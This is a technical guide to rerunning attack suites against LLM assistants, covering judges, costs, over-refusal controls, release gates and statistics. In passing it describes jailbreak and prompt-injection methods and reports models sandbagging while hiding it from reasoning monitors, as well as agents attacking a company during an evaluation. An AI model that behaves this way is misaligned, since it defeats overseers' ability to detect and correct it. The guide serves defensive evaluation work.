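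Some tests get no verdict, because the connection may fail or a judge model may write something that the software cannot read as a yes or a no. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples, of which one is correct, one is incorrect, one has a scoring error and one has an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 50%. In the larger example, if 100 of the 5,000 replies had no verdict, the attack success rate would be 300 in 4,900, or 6.1%, but it could be as high as 8% if all the missing replies were successful attacks. The missing replies are worth checking, since a judge model might decline to mark the most harmful ones. Inspect counts missing verdicts only after averaging repeated samples, so by default a prompt with four verdicts and one gap appears as fully scored.

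An attack suite also needs a rule for scoring blocked prompts. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for models from the AI company Cohere, because its service rejected their toxic attack prompts. Blocked prompts should be treated as missing data when testing the model itself, but could reasonably count as passes when testing the whole service, because the filter is part of what protects its users.

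### What a run costs

The price depends on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each model's input and output. Listed prices vary widely between models, so the example assumes round figures of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for both the target and the judge.

| | Calls | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5,000 | 300 | 500 | $28 |
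| Judge | 5,000 | 1,200 | 100 | $17 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | $45 |

The judge processes more text than the target because its input includes the goal, the rule and the whole reply. A panel of three judges would raise the total to $79. A target that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before each reply would add $100 to the cost of the basic run if the provider charges for those tokens as output. At five times the assumed prices, the basic run would cost $225.

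Adaptive attacks cost much more. Suppose an attacker model gets ten turns with the target for each of the 200 goals, and the team repeats each attack five times, giving 1,000 conversations. The target reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, so with 300-token attacker messages and 500-token replies, it takes in about 39,000 tokens over the ten turns. The attacker model takes in a similar amount, and a judge checks each reply. At the same prices, a full conversation costs about 28 cents and the whole run about $276, six times the cost of the static suite for a fifth as many attempts. Conversations that succeed early will cost less. Success may also take many attempts, and NVISO cites an average of 16.2 before one such method, which explores a tree of possible attacks, succeeded against GPT-4o.

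Checking the judge by hand can take longer than the static run. At a minute per reply, one person would need more than four hours to check a sample of 250 and about two working weeks to read all 5,000.

### Why harmless prompts belong in the suite

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and so does an application that has crashed and returns blank replies. Attacks alone cannot distinguish either of them from a safe system, so a suite also needs control prompts, which are harmless requests that the system ought to answer. The share of controls that the system refuses is its over-refusal rate.

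The most useful controls resemble the attacks. For the coercion example, a control might ask what warning signs friends of an abused person should look out for. A model trained to avoid the subject may refuse this too, leaving people who need help worse off. For NVISO's chatbot, the controls would include an ordinary user asking about the weather and an administrator asking for a document. If a developer fixed the access problem by disabling the document tool, the chatbot would pass the attacks on that tool but fail the administrator's request.

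Controls also show whether a transformation works on the target at all. If a model does not answer a harmful request in Base64, it may have recognised the danger, or it may be unable to read Base64. A harmless question in the same encoding tests whether the model can read it. This check matters when comparing a model with a more capable one. In NVIDIA's results, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded attacks than an older GPT-3 model, plausibly because the older model could not decode many of them. If so, the older model's low failure rate was not evidence of protection, and the apparent regression in ChatGPT came from a gain in ability.

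Controls, which are harmless questions, also test the judge. If the judge marks harmless answers to them as successful attacks, it is raising false alarms. A judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a success will do this whenever the model answers a control, as it should. Controls therefore need their own scoring rule, based on whether the reply was a useful answer.

Adding fifty control prompts with the same five transformations and five samples takes 1,250 more target calls, which costs only about $11 in the example. PyRIT already includes prompts that range from benign to harmful. Inspect has separate labels for refusals and empty replies, but its default averaging discards the label that separates a missing answer from a wrong one, so a team that wants to count refusals has to keep the individual results.

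The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate should be read together. If an update cuts attack success from 6% to 2% but raises over-refusal from 3% to 20%, it may have taught the model to avoid the whole subject. If over-refusal had stayed at 3%, the case for a real improvement would be much stronger. Requests that are hard to classify, such as a novelist's question about how an abuser thinks, make poor controls because people will disagree about whether a refusal is a mistake.

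## When is the suite rerun, and what happens when a test fails?

A team should rerun its attack suite after any change that could alter how the system responds to an attack. If a protection has weakened, the team should not release the change until someone has fixed the problem or accepted the risk in writing. The hard parts are working out which changes require a rerun and making sure that a failed test blocks the release.

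Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite for regulated software, such as platforms for running clinical studies. The suite is a compact set of cases that represent the product's main tasks and past failures, and it covers factual accuracy, privacy and bias as well as attacks. The team keeps the cases the same between runs, so a different result points to a change in the system. The suite runs automatically when the team changes the model or its provider, edits the prompt templates or the method for ranking retrieved documents, or makes a major update to the documents themselves. Answers can be worded differently from earlier ones, and a test fails only if an answer breaks a constraint, for example by refusing less firmly or leaking more private data.

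Zhou's list of triggers omits tool permissions, perhaps because the case study is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. It also omits fine-tuning and the safety filter, though Zhou wants developers to test the filter's functions at every code change. *LLM red teaming* (2026), from the evaluation-software company Braintrust, adds tool permissions and software library upgrades.

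### Changes that can reopen an old weakness

Suppose the shop's customer-service assistant runs on another company's model, searches the shop's help pages and can look up orders.

The most obvious reason to rerun the suite is a new model version, because new training can change how a model refuses requests and follows instructions. The shop's instruction never to discuss other customers' orders may have worked only because the old model gave it a lot of weight. Zhou suggests running the full suite and a new round of red teaming after a switch to another provider.

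Fine-tuning, in which a team trains an existing model further on its own examples, can weaken or remove the model's refusals. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend safety regression tests as a defence against attackers who supply bad training data. A team needs these tests even when there is no attacker. If the shop fine-tunes its model on transcripts in which staff nearly always grant the customer's request, the model may learn to grant requests in general. If the team can still run the original model, it can easily compare the two versions by running the same suite on both.

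Braintrust describes how a fix can disappear from the system prompt, the application's standing instructions. Somebody adds a sentence to block an attack, the reason for it is recorded only in an old red-team report, and a colleague later deletes the sentence while improving the prompt. Zhou would require only a focused part of the suite for minor prompt changes. That saves time, but a small edit, such as deleting one sentence, can remove a whole protection.

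The retrieval index is the collection of documents that the assistant searches for answers. New documents can contain hidden instructions, and Natanzi and Tang also warn about stale documents and data leaking between users. Zhou's trigger for a rerun is a "major" update, so the team must decide what counts as major. Who can write to the index is a better criterion than size. A thousand new help pages from the shop's own staff change little, but adding customer reviews lets strangers put text in front of the model, and one malicious review is enough for a prompt injection.

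A new tool permission can make an old jailbreak more harmful. Before the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, the team has to rerun the old suite and also write new tests. None of the old attacks involves a refund, and the judge does not check whether one went through.

Teams often loosen safety filters to reduce false alarms, and a rerun shows what else the looser setting lets through. The rerun should include attacks that use unusual characters, formatting or languages to get past filters. Changing the model can also break a filter. OpenAI uses classifiers that check a model's internal activity for warning signs while it writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these signs differ between models, so the company trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one.

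Teams often make several of these changes in one release. If the new version fails, they can undo the changes one at a time and rerun the failed tests to find the cause. They should also run some attacks with the filter off. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks without its production safeguards, and reran older jailbreaks on the model and safeguards together. The shop can do the same if it runs its own filter.

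### From a code change to a release

Running every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, so teams can divide the suite into tiers. Suppose the shop's suite has the same size and prices as in the earlier cost example, with 5,000 static attack attempts and 1,250 control attempts. Each attempt takes 20 seconds, including the judge's verdict, and the shop can run 50 at once.

| Stage | What runs | Time | Cost | If it fails |
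|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each code change | 40 critical attacks and 10 controls, five tries each | Under 2 minutes | About $2 | The change cannot merge |
| Every night | All static attacks and controls on a test copy; the small set on the live system | About 45 minutes | About $60 | The team investigates, and the next release waits |
| Before a release | All static attacks and controls, plus 1,000 adaptive conversations of up to ten turns | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About $330 | The release does not go out |

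When a developer proposes a change to the shared code, an automated service builds a copy of the application that includes the change and runs the small set. It posts a comparison with the previous results next to the proposal for the reviewer. If a critical test fails, the service blocks the merge.

The team should choose the small set by hand and fill it with the most damaging known attacks, so that every run checks for the same ones. Braintrust's software can instead run the first few tests in a file or a random sample. This is quick, but a random 50 out of 1,000 tests has only a 5% chance of including any particular attack. Braintrust recommends running the full stored set before a merge or deployment, which works for a few hundred prompts but is harder for agents whose tests take 20 minutes each.

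The nightly run covers more attacks and catches changes made outside the code, such as a refreshed index. When it fails, the cause could be any change the team merged that day. If there were 12, the team can test the version after the sixth to see which half contains the problem, then keep halving, which takes at most four runs. Tests on the live system need special accounts, because an attack that succeeds there could issue a real refund.

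Before a release, the team freezes the model version, prompt, index, tools and filter, tests them together, and releases that same combination. If anyone changes a part afterwards, the team starts the tests again. Zhou also suggests a shadow deployment for high-risk uses, in which the new version answers real questions alongside the existing process but nobody acts on its answers. This can reveal problems that the stored tests do not cover.

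A generic configuration for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
suite: shop-attacks, version 14
judge: judge-model-A, rule version 6
compare_to: last accepted release

each_code_change:
  when_changed: [model, prompt, retrieval, tools, filter, libraries]
  run: [critical_attacks, small_controls]
  tries: 5
  on_fail: block merge

nightly:
  test_copy: [static_attacks, controls]
  live_system: [critical_attacks, small_controls]
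  on_fail: alert owner, hold next release

before_release:
  run: [static_attacks, adaptive_attacks, controls]
  on_fail: block release

record: [model version, prompt version, index date, tools, filter version]
```

### A gate rule and its exceptions

Zhou recommends that organisations decide in advance which results will block a release, require further review or start an incident response, but sets no thresholds. Zhou also acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The numbers in the rule below are therefore illustrative.

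> A version must not be released if a critical attack succeeds on any of its five tries, or if the success rate for any type of attack is above 5% of attempts or more than two percentage points above the last accepted release. It must also be held back if refusals of harmless requests rise by more than three points, or if more than 1% of attempts have no verdict. The head of security, but not the product team, may accept any failure except a critical one, and must record the failed tests, the reason for releasing anyway, the measures that will limit harm in the meantime, and an expiry date within 14 days. The failed tests stay in the suite. If a critical attack succeeds on the live system, the team must restore the last accepted model version, prompt, index, tools and filter together within one hour, or switch off the refund tool if the old model is unavailable. The team must rerun the critical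 attacks before closing the incident.

The rule treats critical attacks separately because an average can hide them. In a suite of 5,000 attempts, one attack that exposes a password raises the overall success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Braintrust recommends blocking the change if any safety-critical case regresses, even if the aggregate score is fine, and reserving aggregate thresholds for qualities such as tone.

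The fixed 5% ceiling prevents the attack success rate from rising gradually across releases. If the rule only compared each release with the one before it, a rate of 2% could rise by two points each time and reach 12% after five releases without failing the gate. The right size for the margins depends on how much the results vary by chance, which the team has to measure.

When a test fails, somebody should first read the model's reply and check that the judge and the test settings were right. OpenAI, for example, misconfigured an evaluation of Astra on a health benchmark and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

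If the failure is real, the team should run the same test on the current release. If that release also fails, holding back the new one doesn't protect customers, who are already using a system with the same weakness. The team then needs to repair both versions or temporarily limit what the assistant can do. If the current release passes, the team can keep using it while it repairs the new one.

Rolling back does not undo past harm, such as refunds the shop has paid or private data a customer has seen. It also works only if the team has kept the old version usable, and Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a rollback option as a common weakness in deployed systems.

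### What the laboratories document

Companies that train frontier models have a harder scheduling problem, because a model changes continuously during training. They could in principle test every checkpoint they save. Their published accounts describe dangerous-capability tests on several checkpoints, but the clearest account of adversarial regression testing concerns a model that was about to be released.

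According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company generally runs capability evaluations on several snapshots during training. These evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier snapshots. According to an earlier Anthropic card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company checked 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including some from two partly trained snapshots, for signs that the model had deliberately underperformed.

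Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the other results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place, so the attack success rates in the card may not apply to earlier stages of the model.

Tests for dangerous abilities are useful earlier in development than jailbreak tests. A model may gain a dangerous ability well before launch, when employees are already using it, so an early warning is valuable. Protection against jailbreaks depends heavily on safety training and filters, which may still be incomplete on an early checkpoint, so a failed jailbreak test at that stage is weak evidence about the finished product. Repeating the attacks would become more useful once safety training is under way, because it could reveal whether a later stage of training had undone some of it.

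OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards by rerunning known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of them and searching automatically for new ones. It found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks, and the variations did not produce a working exploit on the benchmark it used. The search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. OpenAI's account does not give the number of old jailbreaks or define a "material" regression, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the rerun was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also ran one set of cyberattack jailbreaks on both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

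OpenAI did measure some of Astra's behaviour during training. For example, it tracked how often the model's written reasoning showed the model taking account of its overseers in a way that undermined a test. It also found that the model's ability to control what appeared in its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. These are repeated tests on checkpoints, but not jailbreak tests.

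Human testers have also worked on checkpoints. Between March and June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to various snapshots of GPT-4o in four phases, and ten of them started with early checkpoints. Because the testers could look for new problems in each phase, this was a long red-team campaign rather than a rerun of a fixed suite.

None of these accounts documents an attack suite that runs on every checkpoint. Anthropic uses the phrase "multiple model snapshots" about capability evaluations. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools, including during training, but this differs from running a suite on every checkpoint because monitoring only catches problems that happen to arise, while a suite presents the same attacks each time. The laboratories may run more tests than they publish.

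After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, before any public release. They test whether the model respects the limits that people set for it. OpenAI also restricts the model for an initial period before making it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. OpenAI's description of the evaluations does not include the pass mark.

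### How gates stop working

Rerunning a failed test until it passes weakens the gate. Suppose a critical attack succeeds on 20% of tries and the suite tries it five times per run. Even without reruns, there is a 33% chance that all five attacks fail and the gate misses the problem. If the team allows two more runs after a failed test and accepts any clean one, that chance rises to 70%. Software teams often rerun unreliable tests because the fault may lie in the network or the test itself. But an occasional successful attack on a language model is a real result, so the team should add the extra tries to the first five instead of replacing them.

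Teams can also raise the threshold, renew exceptions indefinitely, or make the failed version the new baseline. Removing tests can have the same effect, even when done for sensible reasons. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection evaluations because recent models pass nearly all the tests. Evaluations like these no longer show which model is best, but they can still reveal a regression, since a model that fails them has lost a protection its predecessors had. A version that takes little compute could stay in the nightly run.

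Separating responsibilities makes these shortcuts harder to take. Zhou recommends that someone outside the development team review the tests, as banks do with their financial models. Natanzi and Tang treat unsafe policy changes by insiders as a security threat, and suggest approval procedures and audit logs. A company of five people can't fully separate responsibilities, but it can easily keep a written record of each exception.

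Sometimes a company has good reasons to release a model despite a worse result. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed misbehaviour less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told the models to answer dangerous-knowledge questions badly and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was more likely to respect safety restrictions, and added monitoring of its tool use. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It does not say what the limit is, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether a future model has crossed it.

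A suite can also be too slow to block a change. If results arrive two days after a merge, other developers have already built on the change, and it is harder to remove. The search for new attacks is the slowest part. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, counting only the computing for the model under attack. That would take more than eight days on 1,000 A100s. Work on this scale cannot run at every code change, so it has to run separately and pass its findings to the faster tiers.

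Companies that rent a model have the least control, because the provider can change it without their involvement. In its Astra card, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and can differ from the scores at launch. Providers can also change a model's safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company altered some of Fable 5's safeguards after it first published the model's system card. The new safeguards hand certain requests to an Opus model. A suite that sends such a request to Fable 5 may therefore be testing a different model, and the team should record which model answered if the provider reveals it.

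Zhou's framework assumes that the team has logs and some control over the model's configuration, which Zhou concedes may not be true of hosted models. Braintrust recommends scheduled tests for this situation. With a nightly run, the team would notice a change within about a day, while a weekly run could leave customers exposed for a week. If the provider offers dated versions, the team can also choose one and switch only after testing its replacement.

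Scheduled attacks on a hosted model can lead the provider to restrict the test account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers a high risk for cyberattacks, and may suspend accounts in serious cases. A company that sends hundreds of hacking requests every night could therefore be testing a stricter model than its customers use, and would measure too low an attack success rate. Control requests can reveal the problem, because the model would start refusing legitimate security questions from the test account that it still answers for customers. The company can also ask the provider in advance to approve its tests.

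If the nightly run shows that a hosted model has become less safe, the shop may have no earlier version to restore. It can still switch off refunds or move to a second model that it has already tested with the same suite.

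## How can a real regression be told from noise?

A team can tell a real regression from noise by comparing the change in its results with the change it would expect from testing the same version twice. When attacks rarely succeed, this usually takes thousands of attempts or a prompt-by-prompt comparison. The team also has to check that the judge, the attacks and the settings stayed the same, because extra attempts do not correct for a change in the test.

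### The basic comparison

Suppose a suite makes 1,000 attempts on the spring version of an assistant and 1,000 on the summer version. The judge counts 20 successes in spring and 30 in summer, so the attack success rate rises from 2% to 3% of attempts. The two runs together have 50 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 2.5%. If both versions really had that rate, the difference between them would have a standard error (roughly, its typical size by chance) of

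√(2 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

The observed difference of one point is about 1.4 standard errors, a ratio called *z*. By convention, a result is significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone produces 5% of the time. Chance produces a *z* of 1.4 or more in either direction about 15% of the time, so the rise is not significant.

That does not show that the summer version is as safe as the spring one. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 2.4. If the true rates were exactly 2% and 3%, a test of this size would reach significance only about 30% of the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the team needs

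(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 attempts per version.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Detecting a smaller change takes many more attempts, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 attempts per version.

Small suites can therefore miss large changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two small open models before and after fine-tuning. The part of the test that used 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. After fine-tuning on harmless medical advice, one model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 87% to 79%, which was within the noise.

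The same arithmetic helps a team set a gate's margins. The example gate in the previous section blocks a release if the success rate of any attack type rises by more than two percentage points. If the true rate stays at 2% and the suite makes 1,000 attempts of each type, chance alone will trigger that rule in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. With 100 attempts of each type, it will do so in about one in ten.

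### Prompts that share a template

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Attack suites rarely meet this condition. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 20 jailbreak templates, each wrapped around 50 harmful requests. If an update teaches the model to recognise one template, all 50 of its prompts may stop working at once. The suite therefore contains closer to 20 independent attempts than 1,000.

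A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 50 attempts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and *z* in the example falls from 1.4 to 0.6. Repeated tries of one prompt are also correlated, so five tries on each of 200 prompts provide less information than 1,000 independent attempts.

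*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation between related questions from the results themselves. In Miller's analysis of real model scores, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on one reading test but only 10% larger on another. Because the correction varies this much, a team has to measure it on its own suite. Kaplan handled the problem by writing six paraphrases of each question and treating all six as one unit.

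According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. For an attack suite, the narrow question is whether the stored prompts now succeed more often, and enough repeated tries will answer it. The wider question is whether the new version is weaker against attacks like those in the suite. This is usually the question that matters for a release, but repeated tries cannot answer it if the suite has too few templates.

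### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

Since a regression test sends the same prompts to both versions, the team can look at which prompts changed their result. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no results. It ignores every prompt that had the same outcome on both versions, because those prompts show no difference. If the versions are equally safe, each remaining prompt is as likely to have changed in one direction as the other. When *b* prompts succeed only on the new version and *c* only on the old one,

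*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Suppose the 1,000 attempts were 1,000 unrelated prompts, each sent once. Eighteen of the 20 that succeeded in spring succeed again in summer, along with 12 new ones. Then *b* is 12, *c* is 2 and *z* is 10/√14, or about 2.7. An exact calculation, which is better for such small counts, gives a 1.3% probability of a result this extreme by chance. But if none of the 20 spring successes had recurred, *b* would be 30, *c* would be 20 and *z* would be 1.4 again. Both cases have totals of 20 and 30, so a team that saves only totals cannot tell which one occurred.

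If the suite tries each prompt several times, the team can subtract each prompt's success rate on one version from its rate on the other, then calculate the standard error of these differences. Miller calls the gain from this pairing "free", because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The differences for prompts from the same template are still correlated, so the team should use the clustered version of the formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to several models, which would suit a team comparing three or four releases.

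More tries per prompt make smaller differences detectable, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one try to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited tries would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Miller assumes that questions range evenly from easy to hard, but in an attack suite most prompts almost never succeed, so a team should estimate the benefit from its own results.

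### An early study of changing models

In a 2023 study of changing model services, Ma and colleagues asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to classify text as toxic or not, using four wordings of the instructions. They used 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. The task was ordinary classification rather than an attack, but the comparison between versions works the same way.

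Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 comparisons. That figure alone is weak evidence, since chance would lower accuracy in about half of them even if updates had no effect. The size of the falls is more convincing, because accuracy fell by more than five points in 33 comparisons. Some of those falls could still be noise, since with 174 discussions and an accuracy near 80%, a five-point difference between two separate samples is only a little over one standard error. Ma and colleagues report no significance tests. Their clearest result is for the update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which lowered accuracy on the discussions by an average of 16.8 points and raised it on the comments by 11.8.

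Ma and colleagues also found that in 87.9% of the updates that improved overall accuracy, at least one answer went from right to wrong. Many of these changes were not borderline cases, since in 63.8% of them the model gave the same answer all 20 times it was asked. An attack suite's overall success rate can hide a regression in the same way, falling even though the model now complies with a request it used to refuse.

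Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, later compared versions of models that write code, scoring correctness, errors, speed and readability separately. Readability stayed fairly stable, and regressions were most common in the other three. They scored the code with tools such as unit tests, which avoids relying on an inconsistent judge but would work for few attacks.

### Testing many categories at once

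Testing each category separately helps a team find a regression, but it also produces false alarms. In a suite of 55 independent categories, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95^55, or about 94%. Categories that share templates or a judge are not independent, which usually lowers that probability, but the average number of false alarms is still 55 × 0.05, or nearly three per run.

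Statisticians have standard corrections for testing many categories at once. Holm's method sorts the categories by their *p*-values (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance). The smallest must be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009, the next below 0.05/54, and so on until one is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, which suits a gate that blocks releases. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged categories, which suits a nightly run where someone investigates every flag. The library *evalci* (2026) offers both and applies them to every comparison, so users cannot correct only for the ones they choose to report.

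A stricter limit requires more data. To tell 2% from 3% in one category at Holm's first limit, the team needs about 8,400 attempts per version instead of 3,800, or more than 460,000 per version across 55 categories. The team can reduce the total by flagging categories at the 5% level and making fresh attempts only in those. The second run still has to be large. With 1,000 attempts per version, it would confirm a real rise from 2% to 3% only 30% of the time, so the team would dismiss most regressions of that size as noise.

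### Zero successes and repeated tries

An attack that fails on every try may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 tries without a success rule out a rate above 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000. The approximation is poor for very short runs. If an attack fails five times out of five, the exact upper limit is 45%, while 3/*n* gives 60%.

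Low success rates still matter because attackers can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If an update raises the rate to 2%, that chance rises to about 87%. A persistent attacker would benefit from the increase immediately, but the testing team would need thousands of attempts to detect it.

The average attack success rate does not show how many requests are at risk. The average is 1% if every request succeeds on 1% of tries, or if one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 tries at each request, an attacker would succeed on about 63% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second. An update could turn the second case into the first without changing the average.

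Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models from Meta. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% when they changed the temperature and similar settings, except at the highest temperatures. But higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of success, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. A team should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of tries, and compare each only with its own earlier value. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods that mixed the two measures, reporting 31% for one method based on a single reply per request and 89% for the other based on the best of 392.

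### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a run collects 10,000 replies, of which 50 are real failures. The judge catches all 50, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, or about 100. It flags about 150 replies in total, and two-thirds of those flags are wrong. The reported attack success rate is 1.5%, three times the true rate of 0.5%, even though the judge was right about 99% of the replies. In general,

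reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

Even a judge that makes the same errors on both versions obscures part of the change. If the real failures double to 100, the judge will flag about 199 replies, so the reported rate rises by only a third. The evidence is also weaker, with a *z* of about 2.7 instead of 4.1 with a perfect judge.

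Now suppose that real failures stay at 50, but the new version's style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The judge again flags about 199 replies, as it would if real failures had doubled. Chouldechova and colleagues show that checking the judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They also cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

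The quickest check is to read the flagged replies. In the example, reading the roughly 350 flagged replies across both versions would take about six hours at a minute each and would show that the extra flags were false alarms. To find failures the judge missed, the team also has to read a sample of the replies the judge passed.

A gate with a fixed limit needs a different correction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of replies that people have labelled, then adjust the limit. Suppose the limit is a 2% failure rate, and the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The judge would then flag about 2.8% of the replies from a version exactly at the limit (0.9 × 2% + 1% × 98%). The team has to set its limit on flagged replies somewhat below 2.8%, because it knows the judge's error rates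 only roughly. With 10,000 judged replies and human labels for 100 real failures and 400 harmless replies, their formula gives a limit of about 1.9%. Almost all of this margin comes from the 400 harmless replies, because they contain only about four false alarms, too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Labelling 2,000 harmless replies would raise the limit to about 2.3%, so fewer safe versions would fail. Feng and colleagues also found that if the judge is poor enough, the team does better to use only the human labels.

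If a team changes its judge between two versions of a model, the scores may differ because of the judge, and adding more prompts will not remove that difference. Messing analysed 141 replies from four models on a safety benchmark, using three judges, and found that differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score. Kaplan instead tested one judge's consistency by having it score 600 replies twice. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. That conclusion applies more closely to a team that keeps the same judge, as long as the judge treats both versions alike.

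### What to hold fixed between runs

| What might change | How it can look like a change in safety |
|---|---|
| Attacker model | A stronger attacker succeeds more often against an equally safe target, which is one reason for caution about Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
| Judge, its instructions and its cutoff | A stricter judge counts more successes in the same replies |
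| Number of tries and when the attack stops | More tries raise the share of requests that succeed at least once |
| Temperature and reasoning settings | The model may refuse in one setting and comply in another |
| Maximum reply length | A limit can cut off a harmful plan before it becomes harmful, or leave the judge with half a reply |
| Filters and the type of account | A new filter blocks attacks that the model would still answer |
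| Servers | Kaplan found differences of up to about three points for an unchanged model on different servers |

If one of these has to change, the team should rerun the old version under the new conditions. For example, if the attacker model is no longer available, the new attacker should attack both versions, so that only the target differs. If the old version is also unavailable, the team cannot separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the new conditions, and has to start a new baseline.

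Running the old version twice under identical conditions shows how much the results vary by chance. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On one set of questions, the two runs typically differed by about three points, and the 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The check takes one extra run and can reveal problems that the formulas leave out, such as an unreliable server.

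The results from the day a team discovers its attacks make a poor baseline. Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts, each with a 2% chance of success, and the team stores the 20 that work. If it reruns those 20 on the same unchanged model, fewer than one will succeed on average, and the model will seem much improved, because the stored prompts had worked mostly by chance. Kaplan saw a smaller effect like this when a drop of about 18 points in a preliminary run shrank to 12 on newly written questions. The team should rerun new attacks on the old version before using them to judge the next one.

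Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the team wants to study the model at that setting. A request that gets a harmful reply on 30% of tries at the normal temperature might get a refusal every time at zero, so the suite would miss a weakness that users could find. Miller also shows that a temperature of zero can increase the variation between questions, because it turns each question's probability into 0 or 1.

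Holding a setting fixed can also hide a regression. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about seeking power and resources for itself were about as good as those of a version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan produced this change deliberately in one small model, so it may not carry over to larger ones. But operators turn reasoning down to save money, so a team whose users can change the setting should run the suite with reasoning on and off.

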